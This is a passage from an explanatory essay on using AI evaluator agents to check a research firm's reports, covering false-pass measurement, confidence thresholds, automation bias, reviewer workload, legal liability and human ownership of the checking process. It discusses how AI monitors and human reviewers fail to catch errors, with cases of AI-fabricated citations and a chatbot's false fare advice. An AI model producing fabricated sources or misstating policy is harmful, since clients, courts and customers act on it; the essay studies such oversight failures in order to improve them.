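This is only 1.2 points too low, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. But the errors distort the estimate of α much more. Of 1,000 reports, the analysts would label 112 defective, of which 85 really are defective and 27 are sound. If the analysts and the evaluator err independently, the evaluator passes about 17 of the 85 and 26 of the 27. The firm would then measure α as 43 / 112, or 38%, almost twice the true rate.

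Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose the analysts never reject a sound report, but miss 15 of the 20 defective reports that the evaluator passed. They label the other 85 defective reports correctly, and the evaluator passed only 5 of those. The measured α is then 5/85, or about 6%, when the true rate is 20%. This could easily happen if the analysts rely on the same misleading source as the evaluator, or see its verdict before they decide.

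If the firm knows the analysts' error rates, it can correct for them, but it needs more labels. With the rates above, direct checking would take about 370 labels instead of 225 to reach a standard error of 2 points. If the firm doesn't know the rates, it generally can't determine the true share of sound reports from one label per report, however many reports people check.

Choi and colleagues suggest collecting repeated labels, using a procedure to resolve disagreements, or having an expert decide. The research firm could have two analysts separately label some of the sample without seeing the evaluator's verdict. A senior analyst could then settle their disagreements by checking the sources. The senior analyst should also check some cases where the first two agree, since both may have missed the same error.

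## Which cases should people review, and how well do they review them?

The research firm gains little from its evaluator if analysts still read all 1,000 reports a month. They can instead read the reports that the evaluator is most likely to have misjudged, the reports where a mistake would harm the client most, and a random sample of the reports that passed. This works only if the analysts notice errors that the evaluator missed. In experiments, people often overlook an AI's errors, and seeing its reasoning and verdict can make this worse.

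### Rules for exceptions

A report can become an exception because it failed a criterion, the evaluator was unsure, two evaluators disagreed, the task is new, or a mistake would be unusually serious.

A failed criterion is strong evidence that a report is defective. In the running example, 80 of the 125 failed reports (64%) are defective, compared with 10% of all reports.

Low confidence is harder to detect, because the confidence that models report tends to be too high. Another way to estimate confidence is to repeat the evaluation. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a Google DeepMind fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common answer. The higher that share, the more often the model was right. But a model that makes the same mistake every time will also get a high confidence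 score.

Sending a person the cases where two evaluators disagree has a similar limit. If the second evaluator repeats 70% of the first one's 20 false passes, as in an earlier example, the person sees only the other 6.

With a new kind of task, the firm doesn't yet know the evaluator's error rates. The same applies after a change of producer agent.

For stakes, *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which deals with legal cases, compares the cost of a review, c_rev, with the cost of a mistake, c_err. A system should decide alone only if its confidence p, which has to be well calibrated, satisfies

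p > 1 − c_rev / c_err

If a review costs €150 and a mistake costs €1,500, the threshold is 90%. If a mistake costs €15,000, it is 99%.

The formula treats a review as a sure correction, although the paper itself warns that human review doesn't guarantee an improvement. If reviewers correct only a share h of mistakes, a review saves (1 − p) × h × c_err on average, and the threshold becomes

1 − c_rev / (h × c_err)

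With h at 0.5, the 99% threshold falls to 98%. The less reviewers catch, the fewer reports are worth sending to them.

### Choosing a confidence threshold

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) set the threshold using cases that people have already judged. Their LLM judges choose the better of two outputs.

1. Collect labelled cases (500 in the main tests) and record the judge's choice and confidence for each.
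2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and measure how often the judge disagreed with people on the cases above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, to allow for a lucky sample.
4. While the bound stays within the target, lower the threshold and repeat. Keep the last threshold before the bound exceeds the target.

Suppose 200 labelled cases lie above a threshold of 0.95, and the judge disagreed with people on 10 of them, or 5%. The upper bound on the disagreement rate, at 90% confidence, is about 7.6%, which meets a target of at most 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 adds 100 cases, and the judge disagrees with people on 27 of the 300, or 9%. The upper bound rises to 11.5%, so the threshold stays at 0.95 even though the observed rate is below 10%.

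If ε is the target disagreement rate, c the judge's confidence and t the chosen threshold, the method guarantees that

P(judge agrees with people | c ≥ t) ≥ 1 − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of drawing a misleading set of labelled cases. The judge leaves cases below the threshold undecided. A firm can pass these to a stronger model, with its own threshold, and then to a person.

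Jung and colleagues measure the judge's confidence by prompting it five times, each time with different examples of people's choices, and averaging its probabilities. On one benchmark, this cut the typical gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 22 points to 9.5.

On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement and δ at 0.1, the method decided 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 85% decided 95% of cases but met the target in only 0.1% of splits.

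The undecided cases were also harder for people. In a separate sample, an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on those cases, compared with 90% on the cases the judges decided. Some exceptions have no clear right answer, so one analyst's opinion won't settle them.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases come from the same source as the later ones. Jung and colleagues tested the method on cases from a different source by setting the thresholds on some chatbots' answers and applying them to other chatbots'. The method still met the 85% target in 91% of splits, though it decided only 55% of cases. Jung and colleagues also assume that disagreement generally falls as confidence rises.

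In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) retested the method with other judges and got much worse results. About 90% of runs should have met the target of 85% agreement, and the table gives the share that did. Each series of judges starts with a small model and ends with GPT-OSS-120B.

| Data | Llama 3 8B, then Qwen 2.5 72B | Mistral 7B, then Llama 3 70B |
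|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 74.0% |
| Summaries of online posts | 73.6% | 59.0% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 46.9% | 37.0% |

Jin and colleagues blame the confidence scores, because agreement with people did not always rise with confidence. They trained a small network to produce better scores, which raised every figure in the table, but the lowest reached only 42.8%. A firm that adopts such a method should therefore check that the promised rate holds on new cases.

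*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that limits the error rate on average across possible sets of labelled cases. Its judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and an inconsistent preference lowers its confidence. With a target error rate of 10%, errors averaged 9.7% to 9.9% on the three main benchmarks. The share of cases the judge decided ranged from 25% for a small model on a hard benchmark to 98% for a larger one on an easier benchmark. The method needs access to the judge's internal probabilities, which some providers don't supply.

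All three papers test preferences between two outputs, whereas the research firm needs a pass or fail verdict on each report. The firm could use the same procedure on its passed reports, but it would need a much stricter target than 85% or 90%, because 97.7% of those reports are sound. It would need at least 230 labelled reports above a threshold, with no defects among them, to show with 90% confidence that at most 1% of the reports above that threshold are defective (0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.1).

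### The defects that exceptions miss

If analysts judge all 125 failed reports perfectly, they approve the 45 sound ones and stop the 80 defective ones. The 20 defective reports that passed still go to clients because nobody reviews them.

The analysts would also find only one kind of evaluator mistake, the rejection of sound reports, and these reports would make up 36% of their caseload. They might reasonably conclude that the evaluator was too strict and relax it, which would let through more defective reports.

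The firm therefore needs people to check a random sample of the passed reports. A sample of 100 from the 875 has about a 91% chance of containing at least one defective report, and would contain about 2.3 on average. The sample has to be random because checking only the least confident passes would miss the evaluator's confident errors.

On average, the sample misses nearly 18 of the 20 false passes, so it does little to protect clients directly. Reviewing it can show what kinds of error the evaluator misses and, over several months, whether the evaluator is missing more errors. If the false-pass rate doubled to 40%, the expected number of false passes in a sample of 100 would rise from 2.3 to 4.5. That change would be easy to miss in a single month, but over three months the expected total would be about 13 instead of 7.

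The firm should check a larger share of the passed reports in which a mistake would cost more. Suppose 75 of the 875 passed reports will support large investments, and a mistake in one of these costs ten times as much as a mistake in a routine report. If defects are equally common in both groups, the firm can estimate the total cost of mistakes most precisely by dividing its checks in proportion to each group's number of reports times the cost of a mistake. That ratio is 75 × 10 to 800 × 1, so each group gets about half the checks.

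To estimate the overall defect rate, the firm then has to weight each group by its actual share, as it does with passed and failed reports.

The firm should review all of its highest-stakes reports, not just a sample. A passed report has a 1 in 44 chance of being defective, so if reviewers caught every defect, a review would be worthwhile whenever a mistake costs more than 44 times as much as the review. If they caught half, the threshold would be 88 times. These figures assume that high-stakes reports are defective as often as others. If high-stakes reports are harder to write, and so defective more often, the threshold should be lower.

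### Do people rely too much on an AI's verdict?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount contrary information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following incorrect advice from overlooking a problem that the system did not flag. An analyst who knows that a report has passed could easily make the second mistake.

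Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers a task much like checking a market report. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error.

| Planted error | Share caught |
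|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This made them less likely to reject wrong figures, but also less likely to reject correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect.

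Everyone in the experiment saw an AI answer, so the results don't show how many errors people would have caught without one. The low rate for rule errors may simply mean the rules were hard to apply. Even so, a firm can't assume that a reviewer will catch an error just because the evidence is on the same page.

Jain and colleagues did include people working alone. They had online raters check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, and varied how much of a fact-checking model's work the raters could see. The figures below cover 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower. The model judged about 60% of these correctly.

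| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence only | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

Seeing the model's full output helped raters when the model was right but misled them when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Seeing only the evidence helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Seeing only the verdict, without reasoning or a confidence score, didn't make raters significantly worse either, which suggests that persuasive arguments cause much of the harm.

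By a later round, the raters had become better at the task without help, and evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them the model's full output, including its confidence, now made them less accurate.

Experts may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, and similar studies that did find bias had much weaker evidence of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy had an 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, compared with 18.2% for the public.

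Seeing an AI review may not help experts find more of the serious problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers looked for problems in code. Those who started from a ChatGPT review found more of the minor problems but not significantly more of the serious ones, and were no more confident. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that after a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, 13.8% of survey respondents said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. This is only weak evidence that the other respondents weren't influenced, because people may not notice when advice influences them.

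### What happens when the volume of work doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Output per developer roughly doubled, but only after ten months. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

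| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that received no written comment from a reviewer roughly quadrupled.

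The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, and developers who submitted AI-written changes did not go on to fix bugs more often than they added features. This is evidence for delegating checks, since a large increase in bad code should have led developers to undo more changes. The AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for.

But He and colleagues treat it only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Developers may leave a defect in place or repair it without reverting the change, and code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years. Reversals also become a smaller share of the total when new work grows quickly. The research firm would have the same problem if it counted client complaints, because a client who never learns that a forecast was presented as actual sales won't complain.

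If the firm doubled its output to 2,000 reports a month, it would have 250 failed reports to review instead of 125. The random sample could stay at about 100 reports, because its precision depends mainly on its size. The firm would need more analysts to review the failed reports, or a rule for which ones to hold or return to the producer agent without human review.

### Can a tired reviewer do worse than the evaluator?

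People are more likely to review poorly when they are overworked. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research from aviation, medicine and the military in which people were especially likely to skip independent checks under heavy mental load.

An analyst who reviews failed reports can release a defective one that the evaluator had correctly stopped. Suppose analysts release 97% of the sound reports among the 125 exceptions. In the table, careful analysts also release 15% of the defective reports, and tired analysts release 50%.

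| Who decides the exceptions | Sound reports released | Defective reports released | Defective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the firm holds them all | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Careful analysts | 899 | 32 | 3.4% |
| Tired analysts | 899 | 60 | 6.3% |

Even careful analysts rescue 44 sound reports but let through 12 more defective ones, which raises the defective share. On those figures, letting them overrule the evaluator is worthwhile only if a defective report costs the firm less than about 3.6 times what a sound one earns. With tired analysts, the limit falls to 1.1 times. The results would be better if analysts also repaired the faults they found. An analyst who wants to overrule a fail should have to show why the evaluator's specific objection is wrong.

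The evaluator may also judge the reports it passes more accurately than people do. In Jain and colleagues' test of 1,918 sentences, their model was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of the raters 80.6%. The raters did better only on the 280 low-confidence sentences, where they were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. On the other 1,638, the published figures imply about 92% for the model and 82% for the raters.

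The results support sending people the uncertain cases. Using the raters' verdicts on those cases and the model's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, and showing the raters evidence raised it to 91.3%.

This doesn't mean people should stop checking confident passes. The raters were not trained fact-checkers, and the researchers judged both them and the model against labels from more careful human raters. The firm needs similarly careful reviewers for its sample. Among 100 sampled passes, the careful analysts in the table would catch about two defective reports and wrongly flag about three sound ones, so a senior analyst should check each flagged report against its sources before the firm counts it as a false pass.

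### Making human review more reliable

*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. The research firm can put the reports the evaluator failed and a sample of those it passed in one queue, and hide the verdicts. The analyst gets the report, the rubric and the sources, records a verdict, and only then sees the evaluator's. An analyst who knows that a report passed may expect to find no defects, but about 82 of the 225 reports in the mixed queue are defective.

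The firm can also record how often analysts change their minds. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes a measure of automation bias that counts correct first judgements overturned by wrong advice. If analysts often change "fail" to "pass" on reports that turn out to be defective, the evaluator is misleading them.

Judging a case before reading the evaluator's findings takes longer than reading them first, and staff may not like it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers at a Swedish company generally preferred to start with the AI's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory checks can become a formality or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. The firm could require an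 independent verdict for the random sample and high-stakes reports, and show reviewers only the evaluator's evidence for routine exceptions.

A firm can plant errors to test whether its reviewers are catching anything. If an analyst finds 15 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a standard error of about 10 points. The planted errors should resemble the ones the firm worries about, because some kinds are harder to catch. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of wrong digits but 31% of errors that broke the rules. The firm also has to remove every planted error before a report goes out.

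It is less clear that planted errors keep people alert. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI answers all wrong for some participants and all right for others, and the two groups did equally well afterwards. The study covered a single short session, so it doesn't rule out an effect over months of routine work.

Limiting workload deals more directly with the cause of hurried reviews. On workload, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance what can go out without human review. The firm can find a sensible daily limit by comparing how many planted errors analysts catch early and late in the day. Once analysts reach the limit, the remaining exceptions should wait, so reviewers need the authority to delay a release.

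Each resolved case can also improve the rubric. A false pass found in the random sample may call for a new criterion or access to another source, while a wrongly rejected report may call for clearer wording. The firm should consider both kinds of case before it changes the rubric. Its re-test should include defective reports that the evaluator used to reject, because a change that lets 20 more sound reports pass each month may also let some of these defective ones pass.

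## Who answers to the client when the evaluator is wrong?

The firm that sold the work answers to the client, whoever or whatever checked it. An AI evaluator can't refund the fee, appear before a court or lose a licence. Better rubrics and human checks won't stop every defective report, so sooner or later a client will act on one.

### Why the owner has to be a person

Legal liability is the plainest reason. If a report causes a client a loss, the client can claim against the firm for breach of contract or negligence. More accurate evaluators would mean fewer claims, but the firm would still have to meet the rest. Liability therefore gives the firm a reason to put someone in charge of the risk, though it doesn't by itself oblige anyone to read the report.

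Some professionals, such as lawyers and auditors, also answer personally to courts and regulators, whose rules can require a person to do a check even if a machine would do it better. The rules exist partly because people are more accurate, which could change, and partly because a court can question a lawyer under oath and punish a false answer. The duty would therefore remain even if evaluators improved, unless regulators changed the rules. Market researchers seldom need a licence, so the research firm may have no such duty.

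Another reason to have people read at least some reports is that they may know more about what the client needs. An analyst may know from a phone call that the client is about to bid for a distributor in Kraków and cares mostly about one region, but an evaluator can't use what nobody wrote down. For now this is the best argument for human reading, especially as the Center for AI Safety's evaluator accepted far more of the newer models' work than people did. It is also the argument that progress could remove, because an analyst's reading would add little if firms recorded more of what clients told them and evaluators became better than people at predicting what a client would accept.

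Liability and professional duty would still call for a human owner at that point, but mainly to take responsibility for the checking process.

### Deloitte's false references

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

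In a letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) explained that staff had used generative AI for two publishing tasks at the end of the project: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations from the draft citations and the full source list. A review of the AI output corrected some errors and missed others. Six weeks later, in an apology to the client, Deloitte (2025) wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts could be true if staff reviewed the output but fell short of the company's standard. Deloitte does not mention an evaluator agent in either letter.

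Correspondence released by the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, shows that a welfare academic had noticed the errors and contacted a journalist. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, or about 22%. The errors also made more work for the department, which published a corrected report in October 2025 and then had to replace it in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

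An evaluator agent with access to library catalogues could plausibly have caught the false references by looking up each title. If the source list was correct, even a script might have been enough, since it could have compared the list with the finished citations and flagged any cited work that was missing from the list. The evaluator would have needed the text of the judgment to catch the false quotation.

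### Lawyers who had AI check their briefs

On 5 February 2026, a federal judge in New York entered judgment against a company in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* because its lawyer, Steven Feldman, kept filing documents with false citations. By his own count, 14 of the 60 cases cited in his first brief didn't exist. He told the court he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, and admitted he had never fully checked the citations himself. He suggested that the automated check had introduced the errors. Judge Failla didn't believe this, and found that AI had invented the cases and Feldman had failed to verify them.

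Another defendant's lawyer discovered the errors and told Feldman, who then filed two more documents with false citations. Failla punished him for those later filings and his evasive answers as well as the original mistake, so a single false pass wouldn't normally cost a client its case. Feldman's client, however, lost by default and will owe damages the court has not yet set. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client's remaining remedy is to sue him for malpractice.

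A lawyer used a similar method in *Noland v. Land* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case. He had ChatGPT "enhance" his drafts, used other AI platforms to check the results for errors, and filed them without reading them. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000. The other side's lawyers hadn't alerted the court, and apparently learned of the fabrications only when the court raised the matter.

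James Mixon, a managing attorney at that court, argues in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that "AI cannot verify AI". This is a fair summary of a lawyer's duty, since the court held that lawyers can't delegate checking citations to any technology, but it is too broad as a claim about what AI can do. An evaluator that can open a judgment can easily check whether a quotation appears in it. In *Flycatcher*, one false citation led to a page of an unrelated criminal appeal. An evaluator agent with a case-law database could have found this by looking up the citation. Neither lawyer's account describes checking every citation this way, so these cases are weak evidence about what a well-equipped evaluator can do.

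A second human check can fail too. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told a judge that its lawyers hadn't followed its AI policies and that a secondary review had also missed false citations. Another firm in the case, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the false citations, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*.

In each of these cases, someone outside the firm found the errors. But errors that a firm catches before release rarely make the news, so the cases can't show how often internal checks work.

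### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

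In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers, who decided the claim for a tribunal in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's replies accurate, and his decision doesn't mention any checking of them. An evaluator could plausibly have caught the chatbot's error by comparing its reply with the page it linked to.

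Other courts don't have to follow the tribunal's decision, but its reasoning is useful to the research firm. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently gave inaccurate information, and that relying on the information was reasonable and caused a loss. A firm that measures its evaluator's false-pass rate, checks a random sample and acts on the results can argue that it wasn't negligent, which is much harder for a firm that never tested its evaluator. Taking care may not protect the firm if its contract sets a stricter standard, such as a guarantee that every figure is correct.

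### What the rules require

None of the rules discussed here requires the research firm to have a person read every report. Some other kinds of work have stricter rules.

Lawyers in the United States have to verify what they file in court. In *Flycatcher*, Failla applied an earlier ruling that they must at least read the cases they rely on. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) recounts that a federal appeals court considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used AI or that a person had checked its text. The court decided that existing duties were enough. In *Fletcher*, it fined the lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements.

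Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024, gives lawyers more discretion outside court. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer who has tested an AI tool on a smaller set of contracts and found its summaries accurate needn't reread every contract in a large set that the tool summarises. This is similar to measuring an evaluator's error rate on a sample. The opinion doesn't allow lawyers to leave professional judgement to the tool. It is guidance, since each state sets its own binding rules.

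For audits of US listed companies, the standard on supervision (AS 1201) makes one partner responsible for the whole engagement. That partner, or senior staff assisting, must review the team's work, and do so in more depth where the risk of a material misstatement is higher. A separate standard (AS 1220) requires a second reviewer from outside the team to approve the audit before the firm releases its report. This reviewer examines the team's significant judgements and conclusions but doesn't redo the whole audit. The reviewer's role is the closest professional equivalent to an evaluator agent's, but the standard reserves it for a qualified person.

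Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so it doesn't cover an ordinary market report. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Even for these systems, the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

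The Act originally scheduled Article 14 to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A firm with such a system should check which date is in force.

### Can a named owner be blamed without being in control?

A firm could satisfy a demand for "human oversight" by putting an employee's name on every release. Suppose the research firm's owner had to approve all 875 passed reports each month. Over 20 eight-hour days, the owner would have about 11 minutes per report, even without handling exceptions or doing any other work. That isn't enough time to check the sources, but the owner would be easy to blame when a client complained.

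Courts have punished lawyers who held a role without doing the work. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case where the court found that local counsel had failed to "meaningfully participate". Local counsel had to pay 15% of the other side's fees for one stage of the case, more than $14,000, and the visiting lawyers who led the case had to pay over $80,000. An owner who approves work without examining it therefore can't count on being excused because the role was a formality.

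One person's acceptance of blame does not protect everyone else. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that a judge fined the lawyer who took responsibility for the brief $5,000 and three of his colleagues on the case between $1,000 and $3,000. Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026) reports that a New York court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500.

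The objection is right about owners who have a title and no power. But without an owner, nobody would be responsible for noticing when the evaluator gets worse. The firm should give the owner real control over the process, keep the financial liability itself, and judge the owner by how well they run the process rather than by each defective report that gets out.

### What control requires

The owner needs the authority to stop a release, even when a client is waiting or the sales team objects. Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, argues that the owner must be able to stop the work without penalty, or nobody will do it.

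A stopping rule agreed in advance makes it easier for the owner to suspend automatic release. If the research firm's analysts check 100 randomly chosen outputs that the evaluator passed each month and catch every defect, the owner could suspend release whenever they find six or more.

| Defective share of passed reports | Chance of finding six or more in 100 |
|---|---|
| 2.3% (as measured) | about 3% |
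| 4.5% (false-pass rate doubles) | about 30% |
| 10% (evaluator no better than no check) | about 94% |

The rule would cause a false alarm about once every three years and usually catch a complete failure within a month. The owner should also watch the running total to catch a doubling sooner.

The owner needs evidence to decide which reports to stop, and so should be able to open everything the evaluator opened, as well as the client's brief and the producer agent's log. A summary that reads "all criteria passed" gives the owner no basis for disagreeing. The owner also needs working hours set aside for the random sample and the hardest exceptions, and enough analysts to handle the rest.

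Finally, the firm needs a record of each decision. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deliverable | Polish heat pump report, third draft |
| Rubric | Version 7, with six criteria |
| Agents | Model and prompt versions of the producer and the evaluator |
| Evidence | Trade association's sales release; client's sales file |
| Verdicts | Passed criteria 1 to 5; failed criterion 6, "unlabelled estimate" |
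| Override | Analyst changed criterion 6 to a pass, because the figure was rounded and not estimated |
| Release | Name of the person who released it, date and time |

If the client later disputes the figure, the firm can tell from its record whether the rubric lacked a criterion, the evaluator misapplied one or the analyst was wrong to overrule it. It can also find every other report that went out under the same version of the rubric and warn those clients. Without such a record, the firm has to rely on memory. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that a lawyer who had broken his firm's policy on personally reviewing AI research told a New York court he couldn't recall which tool he had used. US standards already require auditors to keep comparable records for seven years, showing who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

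### How independent is the evaluator?

An evaluator can run on a different model from the producer agent and make different mistakes, yet still depend entirely on the firm. The firm chooses the model, pays for it, writes the rubric and sets the cut-off. If too many reports fail near the end of a quarter, a manager can delete a criterion or switch to a more lenient model.

Human auditors have this problem too, because the company they audit pays them. The law therefore limits the company's influence. At US listed companies, a committee of independent directors appoints the auditor and sets the fee. Auditors can't audit their own work, the lead partner has to step down after five years, and a regulator inspects audit firms. An auditor can also resign or publish an unfavourable opinion, and has a licence and a reputation to protect.

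An evaluator agent has one advantage over a human auditor because fear of losing the client's business doesn't influence it. But that fear may influence the people who configure the agent, and the agent can't resign if they weaken the rubric.

Most client reports are never independently audited, so it would be unreasonable to demand an audit of every market report. It is fairer to compare the evaluator with a firm's internal quality control, which can work well without being independent. The research firm can strengthen this control by putting the rubric and the cut-off in the hands of someone whose pay doesn't depend on how many reports go out, and by having a colleague approve each change that person makes. It can also pay an outside expert to check a random sample of released reports, or let large clients add their own criteria. The firm shouldn't tell clients that its reports have been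 independently audited until someone outside the firm can examine the evaluator and publish what they find.
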